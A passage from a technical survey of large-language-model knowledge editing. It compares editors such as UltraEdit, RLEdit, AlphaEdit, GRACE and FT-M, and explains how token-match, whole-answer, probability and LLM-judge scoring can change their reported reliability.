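| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 85.7% | 83.5% | 81.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 79.0% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 75.8% |

With a hundred times as many edits, reliability fell by at most about two points, and on Qwen it rose. Locality rose on all four models. These scores come from the paper's main metric, which is more lenient than having a second language model judge free-form answers. On 20,000 ZsRE edits, UltraEdit's reliability on three models was 82% to 90% by the main metric but only 24% to 53% when free-form answers were judged.

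Only UltraEdit was run on two million edits. Gu and colleagues tested the other editors on 20,000 edits, or 17,000 for WikiBigEdit, because, they say, most are several hundred times slower and some need extra training data. At 20,000 edits, UltraEdit scored far higher than most of them. On Llama-3-8B, for example, it reached 85.7% reliability, compared with 4.5% for AlphaEdit. However, RLEdit also reached 85.7% on that model, and how it would compare with UltraEdit at two million edits is unknown.

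RLEdit would have been fast enough for a run of two million edits, but its need for training data is a bigger obstacle. *More Edits, More Stable* gives the time per edit on Llama-3-8B as 0.07 seconds for UltraEdit, 0.22 for RLEdit and 6.02 for AlphaEdit. At those speeds, two million edits would take about 39 hours with UltraEdit, five days with RLEdit and 139 days with AlphaEdit. In these experiments, RLEdit trained on as many records as it later edited, and a run that edits all of UltraEditBench leaves none for training. Testing RLEdit at that length would require a smaller training set or records from elsewhere.

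UltraEdit has since acquired one competitor at this scale, though a closely related one. *More Edits, More Stable* presents StableEdit, which changes UltraEdit in two ways. It makes some practice edits before the stream begins, so that the running averages start from better values, and it corrects for correlations between the quantities it normalises instead of scaling each one separately. The researchers ran it on two million UltraEditBench edits and on about 500,000 from WikiBigEdit. On the WikiBigEdit run, reliability was:

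| Model | UltraEdit, 17,000 edits | UltraEdit, 500,000 edits | StableEdit, 500,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 73.8% | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0% | 71.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6% | 69.0% | 72.4% |

These results contradict part of the earlier conclusion about editors. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within hundreds of WikiBigEdit edits, while UltraEdit and StableEdit completed the whole benchmark with scores well above those of the unedited models. It is less clear whether they beat LoRA with merging, because their scores are only a little higher than LoRA's 60% to 67%, and the model versions, batch sizes and timing of the tests all differ. Neither Gu and colleagues nor *More Edits, More Stable* included retrieval among the baselines, so both comparisons lack the method that scored above 95% in the original WikiBigEdit study.

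### Dated changes in one, volume in the other

UltraEdit loses 4 to 11 points of reliability between the short and long runs on WikiBigEdit, but at most about two on UltraEditBench, where the long run is four times as long. WikiBigEdit therefore seems to be harder per edit. Some of the gap may arise because the two WikiBigEdit runs differ in content as well as length, since only 17,541 records support the multi-hop test and the short run was probably limited to those.

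WikiBigEdit adds a real order of events, questions that require combining facts, and locality questions that resemble the edits. It suits testers who want to know how an editor would handle the updates a deployed model needs. UltraEditBench has no dates and no old values to replace. Its source, Wikidata5M, dates from 2021 at the latest, so many of the facts may have been in the training data of the models tested on it. Its advantage is length, since an editor that deteriorates only after several hundred thousand edits would appear reliable on any smaller dataset.

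Thede and colleagues designed WikiBigEdit to grow as Wikidata publishes new snapshots, but there is no sign that it has. The code page still describes only a "first instance" with over 500,000 pairs. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), which tests a way to prolong editing, gives the same size, and *More Edits, More Stable* used the same half a million pairs in May 2026. The newest facts in the benchmark are therefore more than two years old. A model trained on text from 2025 may already know many of them, which defeats the purpose of choosing recent changes. The extraction software is public, so a tester can generate later time steps, but there would be no published scores to compare the results with.

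*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a third benchmark drawn from Wikidata, with 311,000 records in 25 subject areas, from the natural sciences to the humanities. The researchers sampled the same number of starting entities for each area to keep popular areas from dominating. They checked the text automatically, then had people evaluate it. The generality and locality questions often involve chains of several facts, reversed relations or alternative names. The main experiments don't use a long stream of edits, and sequential editing appears only in the additional tests. Even so, the questions were difficult. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit reached 84% reliability but only 55% generality, compared with 52% generality before editing.

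## Scoring whether an edit took

Researchers score an edit in four main ways: they match the model's tokens to the target under teacher forcing, match the whole answer, compare the probabilities of the new and old answers, or have an LLM judge read what the model writes. The choice of method can reverse the result. For example, Yang and colleagues made single edits to Llama-3-8B with GRACE and scored them at 99.9% by one method and 1.8% by another.

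### Token match and whole-answer match

Let p be the edit prompt and a₁, a₂, …, a_L the L tokens of the target. Let top(text) be the token that the edited model rates most probable after a given text. Under teacher forcing, where the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens, the model's prediction at position j is

fⱼ = top(p, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

In free generation with greedy decoding, the model continues from its own tokens instead:

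gⱼ = top(p, g₁, …, gⱼ₋₁)

Teacher forcing is convenient because one pass through the model gives all L predictions. Token match is the share of them that are right:

token match = (1/L) Σ [fⱼ = aⱼ]

The bracket equals 1 if the two tokens agree and 0 if they don't. Whole-answer match multiplies the brackets instead of averaging them, so one wrong token makes the score 0:

whole-answer match = [f₁ = a₁] × [f₂ = a₂] × … × [f_L = a_L]

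Reliability is the average of either score over all the edits.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, use an example that shows how far apart the two can be. An edit is meant to change Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose that the edit fails completely and the model still favours Illinois. Counting each word as one token, teacher forcing gives:

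| Position | Target text supplied so far | Model's prediction | Target token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | Illinois | Massachusetts | 0 |
| 2 | Massachusetts | Institute | Institute | 1 |
| 3 | Massachusetts Institute | of | of | 1 |
| 4 | Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology | 1 |

The model has learned nothing and scores 0 on whole-answer match, but it scores 0.75 on token match because the rest of the name is easy to guess once "Massachusetts" is in place.

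An average token match also doesn't show how many answers are fully correct. If 100 answers of four tokens each have a token match of 90%, 40 of the 400 tokens are wrong. Those errors could be spread across 40 answers, leaving 60% fully correct, or confined to 10 answers, leaving 90% fully correct. In general, for a token match of m and answers of L tokens, the share of fully correct answers lies between max(0, 1 − L(1 − m)) and m. For ten-token answers with a token match of 90%, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

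Papers also differ in how they average. Jung and colleagues average over the tokens of each answer, whereas Liu and colleagues describe the score as the proportion of correct tokens in the whole dataset, which gives long answers more weight. If a model gets a one-token answer wrong and a nine-token answer right, averaging by answer gives 50% and pooling the tokens gives 90%.

Token match gives partial credit, so a model can score above zero before any edit. Jung and colleagues found that unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 33.1% on the new ZsRE answers, so an editor that scores 40% on this dataset may have changed very little. Liu and colleagues found that unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 38.5% on ZsRE's unrelated questions. They then used GPT-5-nano to pick out the questions where Llama's answer disagreed with the recorded one. Token match on those questions was still 37.6%, so most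 of the credit did not come from knowing the fact.

Whole-answer match has the opposite weakness: it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the recorded ones. A model might write "MIT", for instance, or answer in a full sentence. On the same unrelated questions, only 0.2% of Llama's answers matched, although GPT-5-nano judged about a third of them consistent with the recorded answers. Wording is less of a problem on edit prompts, because the editor has just pushed the model towards the exact wording of the target.

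### What teacher forcing gives away

Teacher forcing gives the model the content of the answer so far and, because the test ends after L tokens, the answer's length. A user's question would contain neither. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe flaw in earlier tests because it leaks both. The two leaks affect the scores differently, as a short proof shows.

**Claim.** If every token is right under teacher forcing (fⱼ = aⱼ for all j from 1 to L), then greedy decoding from the same prompt reproduces the target (gⱼ = aⱼ for all j from 1 to L).

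*First token.* Neither method has supplied or written any answer tokens yet, so both predict top(p). Hence g₁ = f₁ = a₁.

For a later token j, suppose the first j − 1 tokens of the free answer match the target. The model then receives the same text under both methods, so it makes the same prediction, and gⱼ = fⱼ = aⱼ. By induction, this holds for every token up to L.

Conversely, if greedy decoding produces the target, the model had the correct earlier tokens at every step, so its teacher-forced predictions are also correct. Whole-answer match is therefore the same under both methods as long as the tester checks only the first L tokens. The leaked content can inflate only scores that give partial credit.

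An example from Yang and colleagues shows this inflation. The question asks who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", and the target answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Under teacher forcing, the model predicts "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad", which matches three of the five tokens. When the same model generates freely, it produces "Beyoncé is the writer", which matches none. Whole-answer match is 0 in both cases.

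The proof holds only if the prompt is identical, the decoding is greedy, and each prediction depends only on the text before it. Ordinary language models meet the last condition, but a memory editor might not if its router uses the whole input to choose a memory, because under teacher forcing that input includes the target.

The proof also doesn't cover token L + 1, where the leaked length matters. Neither score measures what the model writes after the target, so a model that writes "Horacio Coppola" and stops gets full marks on both, as does one that repeats the name until it reaches the output limit.

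### Whether the new answer is likelier than the old

CounterFact records contain both a true answer and a false target, which allows a test that doesn't require the model to write anything. The edit counts as successful if

P(new answer | p) > P(old answer | p)

The tester runs the model once with each answer attached to the prompt and compares the probabilities. This also uses teacher forcing, since the model is given the earlier tokens of each answer when it predicts the next one.

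The result can depend on how the test handles answer length. Liu and colleagues describe the comparison between the old and new answers both as a product of token probabilities and as an average per token, and the two can disagree. Suppose the old answer is the single token "Caltech", with a probability of 0.2, and the new answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The product for the new answer is about 0.07, which is below 0.2, so the edit fails. If the test uses the per-token (geometric) average instead, the new answer scores about 0.52 and the edit succeeds.

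The test doesn't show what the model would generate in either case. If "Harvard" had a probability of 0.5 in this example, greedy decoding would begin with "Harvard" rather than either of the two answers being compared. Passing the test shows that the edit changed which of two candidates is more probable, which is weaker evidence than a correct written answer.

### Judging what the model writes

To score free generation, Yang and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini the question, the target and the model's reply, and have it mark the reply correct or incorrect. A correct reply must contain all the important information in the target and nothing that contradicts it. The judge's instructions include worked examples about the names of Barack Obama's children:

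| Reply | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| sasha and malia obama | correct | order and capital letters don't matter |
| A full sentence naming both daughters | correct | extra words are allowed |
| Malia | incorrect | one name is missing |
| Malia, Sasha, and Susan | incorrect | one name is false |
| "Malia and Sasha" four times over | incorrect | the answer is repeated |

Unlike token match, a judge can accept a paraphrase and gives no credit for half an answer. Because of the fees, Gu and colleagues limited the judged tests to ZsRE. They reuse these instructions but with a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, and replies of up to 512 tokens. Judged scores from different papers may therefore reflect different judges and length limits.

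Jung and colleagues use a simpler rule in their main tests, where a reply of at most 16 tokens passes if it contains the exact text of the target. A reply that repeats the answer passes, and so would one that mentions the target but rejects it, while a correct paraphrase fails. They make each edit with a bare prompt but test free generation with a question-and-answer format inside the model's chat template. The gap between their token-match and free-generation scores therefore combines the effects of changing the prompt, the decoding method and the matching rule.

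### QAEdit and the single-edit results

Yang and colleagues built the QAEdit dataset from ordinary question-answering tests. It combines 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, 11,313 from the trivia collection TriviaQA, and all 4,326 from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Yang and colleagues checked some of GPT-4's rewordings by hand.

Art and culture (5,277 questions) and history and politics (4,070) make up nearly half of the dataset, while economics and business has only 463. Some recorded answers are wrong. For example, one record lists the boxer Mary Kom as the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. She joined in 2016, more than 60 years after the first woman was nominated.

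On the questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong, the six editors averaged only 38.5% when a judge marked freely written answers. The usual scoring gave 96.8% for the same edits. Real questions might simply be harder to edit, so Yang and colleagues also ran both kinds of test on ZsRE and CounterFact. They call the older kind "synthetic" and their own WILD, short for "Without Intervention, Live Decoding". The two differ in four ways:

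| Choice | Synthetic | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the edit prompt alone | an instruction to answer, then the question |
| Decoding | teacher forcing | free generation |
| End of the answer | length of the target | a full stop, a new line or the model's own end marker |
| Comparison | token match | LLM judge, or exact match as a cheaper option |

The editors were FT-M, MEND, ROME (in a corrected version), MEMIT, GRACE and WISE. The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, though MEND doesn't work with Llama-3. Each edit started from the original model, so damage from earlier edits played no part. Average reliability over the 17 combinations of editor and model was:

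| Dataset | Synthetic | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

Scores fell sharply on all three datasets, so the scoring explains most of the decline. QAEdit is only about five points harder than ZsRE under WILD. The averages conceal large differences between editors, as the full QAEdit results show (synthetic score first, then WILD):

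| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% → 61.1% | 100.0% → 56.2% | 100.0% → 56.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% → 33.3% | 90.3% → 54.4% | not tested |
| ROME | 95.5% → 58.5% | 84.5% → 55.5% | 98.7% → 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% → 55.2% | 85.0% → 56.3% | 96.7% → 64.9% |
| GRACE | 98.3% → 1.2% | 99.1% → 1.8% | 99.9% → 1.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% → 21.6% | 97.9% → 2.4% | 91.0% → 12.1% |

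GRACE and WISE lower the WILD averages substantially. Without them, the average rises from 39% to about 56% on QAEdit and from 44% to about 64% on ZsRE, still far below the synthetic scores. The ranking of the editors also changes with the scoring method. On Llama-3, GRACE falls from second under synthetic scoring to last under WILD, while ROME rises from third to first. A reader who chose an editor by its synthetic score could easily pick one that hardly works when the model writes its own answers.

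### Changing one choice at a time

To separate the effects of the four choices, Yang and colleagues took 3,000 random QAEdit questions, edited Llama-3-8b with five of the editors and changed one part of the test at a time. Arranged as a sequence, their results show reliability falling from the synthetic test to WILD. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
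|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Free generation, cut at the target's length | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge instead of token match | 75.1% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Adding a short instruction to answer the question, with the labels "Q" and "A", lowers the scores of four of the editors by about 6 or 7 points and GRACE's by almost 59. The added words seem to keep the prompt from matching GRACE's stored corrections. GRACE's remaining 41.2% may be mostly partial credit that an unedited model would also get.

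Free generation lowers the editors' scores by another 8 to 38 points when the instruction is present, because errors can carry over to later tokens.

Replacing token match with the judge as the metric lowers scores by 3 to 11 points. Exact match, which requires the same text as the target, gives scores close to the judge's at this stage (71.8% for FT-M and 78.3% for ROME), so a tester on a small budget loses little by using it on truncated answers. Yang and colleagues rejected BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, because it overrates false answers that resemble the target.

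When outputs run until the model stops generating, instead of being truncated, scores for FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE fall by 18 to 37 points, more than they fall from free generation. GRACE is the exception because its score was already close to zero.

Without the instruction, the difference between decoding and truncation is even greater:

| Test without the instruction | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
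|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Free generation, cut at the target's length | 100.0% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
| Judge instead of token match | 100.0% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Model decides where to stop | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% | 4.6% |

FT-M behaves as the proof predicts. It gets every token right under teacher forcing, so it still writes every target perfectly when teacher forcing is removed. Its score drops from 100.0% to 20.2% once the test includes whatever comes after the target. For all five editors, the length limit hid far more failures than teacher forcing did.

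The size of each effect depends on the other choices, so no single percentage can represent the effect of teacher forcing or of the prompt. The instruction lowers every score under teacher forcing, but when the model decides where to stop, the instruction raises FT-M from 20.2% to 52.8% and ROME, MEMIT and WISE by 6 to 8 points. Yang and colleagues attribute these gains to the instruction making the model more likely to end its answer.

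The paper attributes the collapse of GRACE and WISE under WILD mainly to false information that the models add after a correct answer, but these tables only partly support that explanation. It fits GRACE without the instruction, where the score falls from 99.2% to 30.1% at the last step, when answers are no longer cut to the target's length. But WILD includes the instruction, and with it GRACE scores only 0.3% even when answers are cut, so it almost never produces the correct answer in the first place. WISE has both problems, since its score is already down to 48.2% when answers are cut and drops to 10.8% when they aren't.

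A few of the published figures differ slightly between tables. ROME's judged score with the instruction and the length limit is 78.9% in one table and 78.3% in another, and MEMIT's is 70.7% and 70.4%. So differences of less than a point between editors are too small to rely on.

### Whether the stricter test is too strict

One objection to WILD is that it tests both whether the model gives the new answer and whether it stops there. A target such as "Horacio Coppola" contains no end-of-answer marker, so an editor that only makes those tokens more likely hasn't trained the model to stop after them. The model may also have failed to stop before the edit. Llama-3-8b and Mistral-7b are base models, not trained as assistants, and may well keep writing after they answer a bare question. The controlled study doesn't show how often the unedited models do this, so it can't separate damage caused by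 the edit from behavior that was already there.

The judge makes this worse by marking a repeated correct answer wrong. Yang and colleagues give three examples of what edited models write when nothing cuts them off:

| Question | Target | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics? | Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | the name, over and over |
| Who was the first lady nominated member of the Rajya Sabha? | Mary Kom | that Mary Kom is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics |
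| When does April Fools' Day end at noon? | April 1st | that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd |

These failures differ in severity. In the Röntgen case, the edit succeeded and the output is clumsy, but the judge's instructions require a fail. The Mary Kom reply contains the target but drifts off the subject, so a judge could reasonably mark it either way. The April reply adds a contradiction and deserves to fail. Yang and colleagues don't report how common each kind of failure is, so we can't tell how much of FT-M's fall to 20.2% comes from repetition and how much from false statements.

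The stopping rule can itself cause errors. It seems to end generation at the first full stop, which would cut "J. K. Rowling" off after "J."

Even so, the case for a test like WILD is strong. Users see the whole reply, not a version cut to the target's length, and endless repetition makes a model hard to use even when the repeated fact is right. The objection is to combining everything in one number, and a tester can avoid that by saving the full text of each reply and scoring it twice, once cut to the target's length and once as written. The first score shows whether the edit produced the new answer, and the gap between the two shows how often the model spoiled it by continuing. For FT-M without the instruction, the scores would be 100.0% and 20.2%, which suggests that the model gives the new answer but fails to stop. For GRACE with the instruction, they would be 0.3% and 0.0%, which suggests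 that the new prompt didn't trigger the edit.

### When "exact match" gives partial credit

Names of metrics can be misleading. Gu and colleagues say that their main metric is "Exact Match", following the AlphaEdit and RLEdit papers. Their formula counts an edit as successful if the target is the model's most probable output for the prompt. Read literally, this is whole-answer match. But their scores for unedited models are much too high for that, as a comparison with the figures from Liu and colleagues shows. All four rows are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE before any editing:

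| Source | Questions | Metric named in the paper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | edit prompts | exact match | 36.8% |
| Gu and colleagues | unrelated questions | exact match | 38.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | unrelated questions | token match | 38.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | unrelated questions | whole-answer match | 0.2% |

The UltraEdit scores are almost certainly token match. On unrelated questions, the "exact match" score is within half a point of token match and far from whole-answer match. The score on edit prompts is also consistent with token match, since Wang and colleagues reported 36.6% for Llama-3-8B on ZsRE edit prompts with a metric that gives partial credit. The garbled outputs in the UltraEdit paper's case studies also suggest token match.

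The same is probably true of AlphaEdit's ZsRE scores. Liu and colleagues measure reliability as the AlphaEdit paper does and get 38.1% on the edit prompts before editing. The practice may have come from earlier code. Yang and colleagues found that the released code for ROME and an early version of EasyEdit both attach the target to the prompt before collecting the model's predictions, and they argue that later projects inherited this way of testing without intending to. EasyEdit now offers both kinds of test.

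UltraEdit's reliability on ZsRE with Llama-3 is 90.1% after 20,000 edits. If this were whole-answer match, about nine in ten answers would be fully correct. If it is token match and the answers are about four tokens long, the share of fully correct answers could be as low as 60%. The two measures would agree if every answer were a single token, but even a one-word answer can be several tokens long, especially if it is an unusual name.

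A paper's evaluation code shows which metric the paper uses. If the script adds the target's tokens to the input and averages the matches over positions, the score is token match under teacher forcing, whatever the paper calls it. If the script requires every position to match, the score is whole-answer match, and by the proof above, free generation up to the target's length would give the same result. If no code is available, the unedited model's score is a clue. A reported exact match of 30% or 40% on ZsRE before any editing almost certainly includes partial credit.

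## Scores after many edits when the model writes its own answers

The WILD scores in the previous section came from single edits, with the model reset each time. Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits in a row, one per update, and scored the results both ways. The table gives reliability, with the synthetic score first and the WILD score second:

| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
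|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3% → 53.1% | 96.0% → 45.4% | 92.5% → 22.9% |
| WISE | 80.2% → 19.5% | 73.5% → 6.0% | 52.6% → 7.2% |
| GRACE | 37.0% → 1.5% | 41.6% → 1.8% | 36.8% → 2.2% |
| ROME | 11.4% → 0.1% | 5.9% → 0.1% | 3.4% → 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 5.7% → 0.2% | 5.8% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | not tested |

FT-M averages 40.5% under WILD. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for the other editors, but that figure matches their table only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is about 2.8%.

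ROME had the highest score on the single-edit WILD test on Llama-3 but scores close to zero here, while FT-M, which scored lower on single edits, comes first. A free-generation test on single edits is therefore a poor predictor of which editor will still work after many edits.

GRACE's synthetic scores of 37% to 42% are probably mostly partial credit, since they are within about a point of its single-edit scores on reworded questions, where its stored corrections rarely applied. Other papers report 98% or more for GRACE after 1,000 ZsRE edits, while Yang and colleagues got 26% to 35% on the same dataset with teacher forcing. The editor's settings or some other detail of the set-up must matter a great deal.

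FT-M's lead is less consistent than the QAEdit results suggest. It has the highest synthetic reliability in all nine combinations of three datasets and three models. Under WILD, however, its score on ZsRE with Llama-3 falls from 87.9% to 1.3%, below WISE (9.8%), GRACE (3.3%) and ROME (2.0%).

### The same 20,000 edits scored twice

Gu and colleagues published two sets of ZsRE results for their editor, UltraEdit, and its competitors. One set uses their main metric, which is almost certainly token match, and the other uses an LLM judge to score freely written replies. The main-metric results were measured after 20,000 edits. The table of judged results doesn't include the number of edits, but it lists UltraEdit under the name that the paper's other tables use for the 20,000-edit run, so the two sets are very likely comparable.

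| Editor | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit | 85.3% → 24.5% | 90.1% → 52.9% | 82.0% → 32.7% |
| RLEdit | 72.6% → 7.8% | 91.3% → 47.1% | 84.7% → 17.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0% → 0.0% | 74.3% → 58.5% | 16.3% → 0.1% |
| WISE | 34.0% → 0.9% | 40.9% → 8.9% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning | 13.7% → 0.2% | 12.2% → 0.0% | 14.0% → 0.4% |

On Llama-3, the top three editors by token match are RLEdit, UltraEdit and AlphaEdit, in that order, and the judge's scores reverse it. On Qwen2.5, UltraEdit and RLEdit swap places. On Mistral, the same editor ranks first by both measures, but UltraEdit's score is more than two thirds lower under the judge and RLEdit's is almost nine tenths lower.

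Mistral is the only one of the three that isn't trained as an assistant, so some of its replies may fail because it doesn't stop after the answer. Gu and colleagues left GPT-J out of the judged test because it follows instructions poorly. They give no judged scores for unedited models, though such scores would help separate this problem from damage done by editing.

The fall on Llama-3 looks less dramatic after subtracting the unedited model's scores. That model already scores 36.8% by token match, so UltraEdit adds about 53 points. In another study, a judge gave the same unedited model 2.8% on ZsRE. If that figure is roughly right for this test too, UltraEdit adds about 50 points by the judge's count. On the same assumption, RLEdit's gain shrinks from 55 points by token match to 44 by the judge's count, while AlphaEdit's grows from 38 to 56. The difference in baselines therefore explains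 much of the fall in UltraEdit's score, but switching to the judge still reverses the ranking of the three methods.

### What a reversal means for "the best editor"

The range of possible results for a given token match, derived in the previous section, shows when a lead is safe. Suppose every target has L tokens, and two editors have token matches m₁ and m₂, with m₁ the higher. The first editor must have more fully correct answers only if its worst case beats the other's best case:

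1 − L(1 − m₁) > m₂

On Llama-3, RLEdit has a token match of 91.3% and AlphaEdit 74.3%. If the targets are one or two tokens long, this lead guarantees that RLEdit also has more fully correct answers. At four tokens, as few as 65% of RLEdit's answers and as many as 74% of AlphaEdit's could be fully correct, so either method could be ahead. The 1.3-point gap between RLEdit and UltraEdit doesn't establish which has more fully correct answers unless the targets are single tokens. Even when a lead is large enough to establish this, it covers only the text up to the target's length, and only for the prompt used.

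Gu and colleagues write that UltraEdit outperforms all baselines in nearly every setting, under both kinds of scoring. On ZsRE reliability, however, it leads on only one of the three models in the table by token match, and on two by the judge. It has the best judged average (36.7%, against 24.0% for RLEdit and 19.5% for AlphaEdit) because AlphaEdit fails almost completely on Mistral and Qwen2.5. The judged results suggest that UltraEdit is the safer choice across models, although AlphaEdit produces the new answer most often on Llama-3.

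Even that second conclusion is tentative. AlphaEdit leads by 5.6 points, but Wang and Li changed a different editor's scores by over 20 points by shuffling the edits. Anyone claiming that one editor is best needs to specify the model, the scoring, the number of edits and the batch size, and to test a small lead across several orderings of the edits.

### Metric, reply length and batch size

The choice of scoring method can change how editors rank, even without a long stream of edits. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared four editors on two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Two of the editors, MEMIT and LoRA, change the model's weights. The other two put facts into the prompt; one includes the whole batch, and the other includes only the four facts closest to the question. Each batch started from the original model, so the tests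 don't measure whether earlier edits last through later ones.

These are the CounterFact results for GPT-J with 16 edits per batch. The scores are averages over all the dataset's test questions, including those about other facts:

| Editor | Token match | New answer likelier than old | Target appears in 20 generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 31.2% | 86.6% | 46.2% |
| Whole batch in the prompt | 39.1% | 79.4% | 51.1% |
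| Retrieved facts in the prompt | 36.5% | 80.0% | 50.5% |
| LoRA | 35.6% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| None | 9.5% | 61.4% | 20.0% |

MEMIT scores best of the editors when the test compares the probabilities of two answers, as CounterFact does, and worst by token match. Pohl and colleagues say it is also the worst when the model writes its own answers, but LoRA scores slightly lower in their figures.

In their results on RippleEdits, a dataset that tests how edits affect related facts, the unedited GPT-J scores lowest by token match, with 35.3%. When the test looks for the target in generated text, it scores higher than every editor, with 54.3%. Some of the questions check that the model still knows what it knew before, and an unedited model passes those by design. An overall score that mixes them with questions about new facts can therefore favour an unedited model.

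Batch size also changes how the methods rank. Pohl and colleagues tried batches of 1 to 2,048 edits. Putting the whole batch in the prompt worked well for small batches, but scores on ZsRE and CounterFact dropped sharply beyond 64 edits, when the facts no longer fit in the prompt. MEMIT's scores fell less as batches grew. LoRA, whose settings they had tuned for batches of 16, mostly did much worse on larger ones.

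They also checked the string-matching rule by hand on 200 sets of replies. One prompt asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, with "Rome" as the target. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament, then added that he was born in Rome, and the rule counted the mention of Rome as a success. Such false passes became more common once replies exceeded about 30 tokens, and they affected some editors more than others. On GPT-J, scores for retrieved facts rose relative to those for the whole-batch prompt as replies got longer, probably because retrieved facts led to more accidental matches.

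A small LLM judge can agree with human raters less often than string matching, which simply searches the reply for the target. On replies of 24 tokens, string matching agreed with the raters 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. A judge with 32 billion parameters agreed 90% to 96% of the time, but one with 7 billion agreed only 63% to 76% of the time.

### Training the model to produce the new answer

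Two recent editing methods aim to close the gap between the answer a model has stored and the answer it writes. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edits in two stages. The first stage fine-tunes selected layers on each edit in turn and limits how far training can shift each token's probability. It trains on a chain of reasoning that the model wrote itself, with the new answer placed at the end, rather than on the new answer alone.

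The second stage, called consolidation, uses reinforcement learning. For each edit question, the model writes eight complete replies. An automatic rule scores them, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Accuracy makes up 70% of the score. The rest depends on whether the reply follows the right format, avoids extra material, and gives reasoning that agrees with its answer.

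Li and colleagues tested consolidation on other editors too. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made one at a time, GPT-4.1 judged the model's full replies:

| Editor | Reliability before consolidation | Reliability after consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| FT-M | 16.6% | 62.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 50.4% |

EtCon with both stages reached 73.5%. Consolidation barely helps an unedited model, probably because the model so rarely writes the new answer that there is little to reward. It also cannot repair a collapsed model. In a test on Qwen2.5 with QAEdit, AlphaEdit scored 0.0% both before and after consolidation.

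On CounterFact, the first stage alone brought Llama-3 to only 3.3%, and consolidation raised the score to 67.1%. The details of the reward also matter. Reliability was 56.1% without the reward for leaving out extra material and 51.6% without the reward for consistency. When asked for the citizenship of the football coach Fernando Santos, with the United States as the target answer, one model answered the United States and immediately corrected it to Portugal. Another gave both countries.

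These gains were made on a less demanding stream of edits, because consolidation goes back over the whole set after the editor has finished. Most of the editors that EtCon is compared with get no such second pass. The fairer comparison is with FT-M plus consolidation, which EtCon beats by about 11 points on Llama-3 with ZsRE and by 33 on Qwen2.5 with QAEdit. Consolidation is also slow, since fifteen training steps took about an hour on eight high-end processors and the full procedure has 100. A user who needs a correction to work immediately would have to rely on the first stage alone. In a longer run of 3,000 edits, EtCon's reliability fell to 58.2%, while FT-M's dropped almost to zero.

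GLIME, the editor that Jung and colleagues propose, spreads the extra training over the stream. At each edit, it also trains on a few earlier edits and on a pair of replies to an unrelated request, one better than the other. The loss for the pair falls as the model comes to prefer the better reply:

preference loss = −log σ(log P(better reply) − log P(worse reply))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. GLIME also removes the part of each weight change that points in directions used by recent edits.

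The next table gives reliability under teacher forcing, then under free generation, where a reply passes if it contains the target. The streams have 743 edits from ZsRE and about 1,000 from MQuAKE, a dataset designed to test reasoning with edited facts:

| Editor | MQuAKE, Llama-3.1 | ZsRE, Llama-3.1 | MQuAKE, Qwen2.5 | ZsRE, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME | 93.7% → 83.0% | 91.5% → 67.0% | 95.8% → 77.2% | 94.8% → 41.7% |
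| AlphaEdit | 91.2% → 60.4% | 88.2% → 53.8% | 98.6% → 20.1% | 98.4% → 35.4% |
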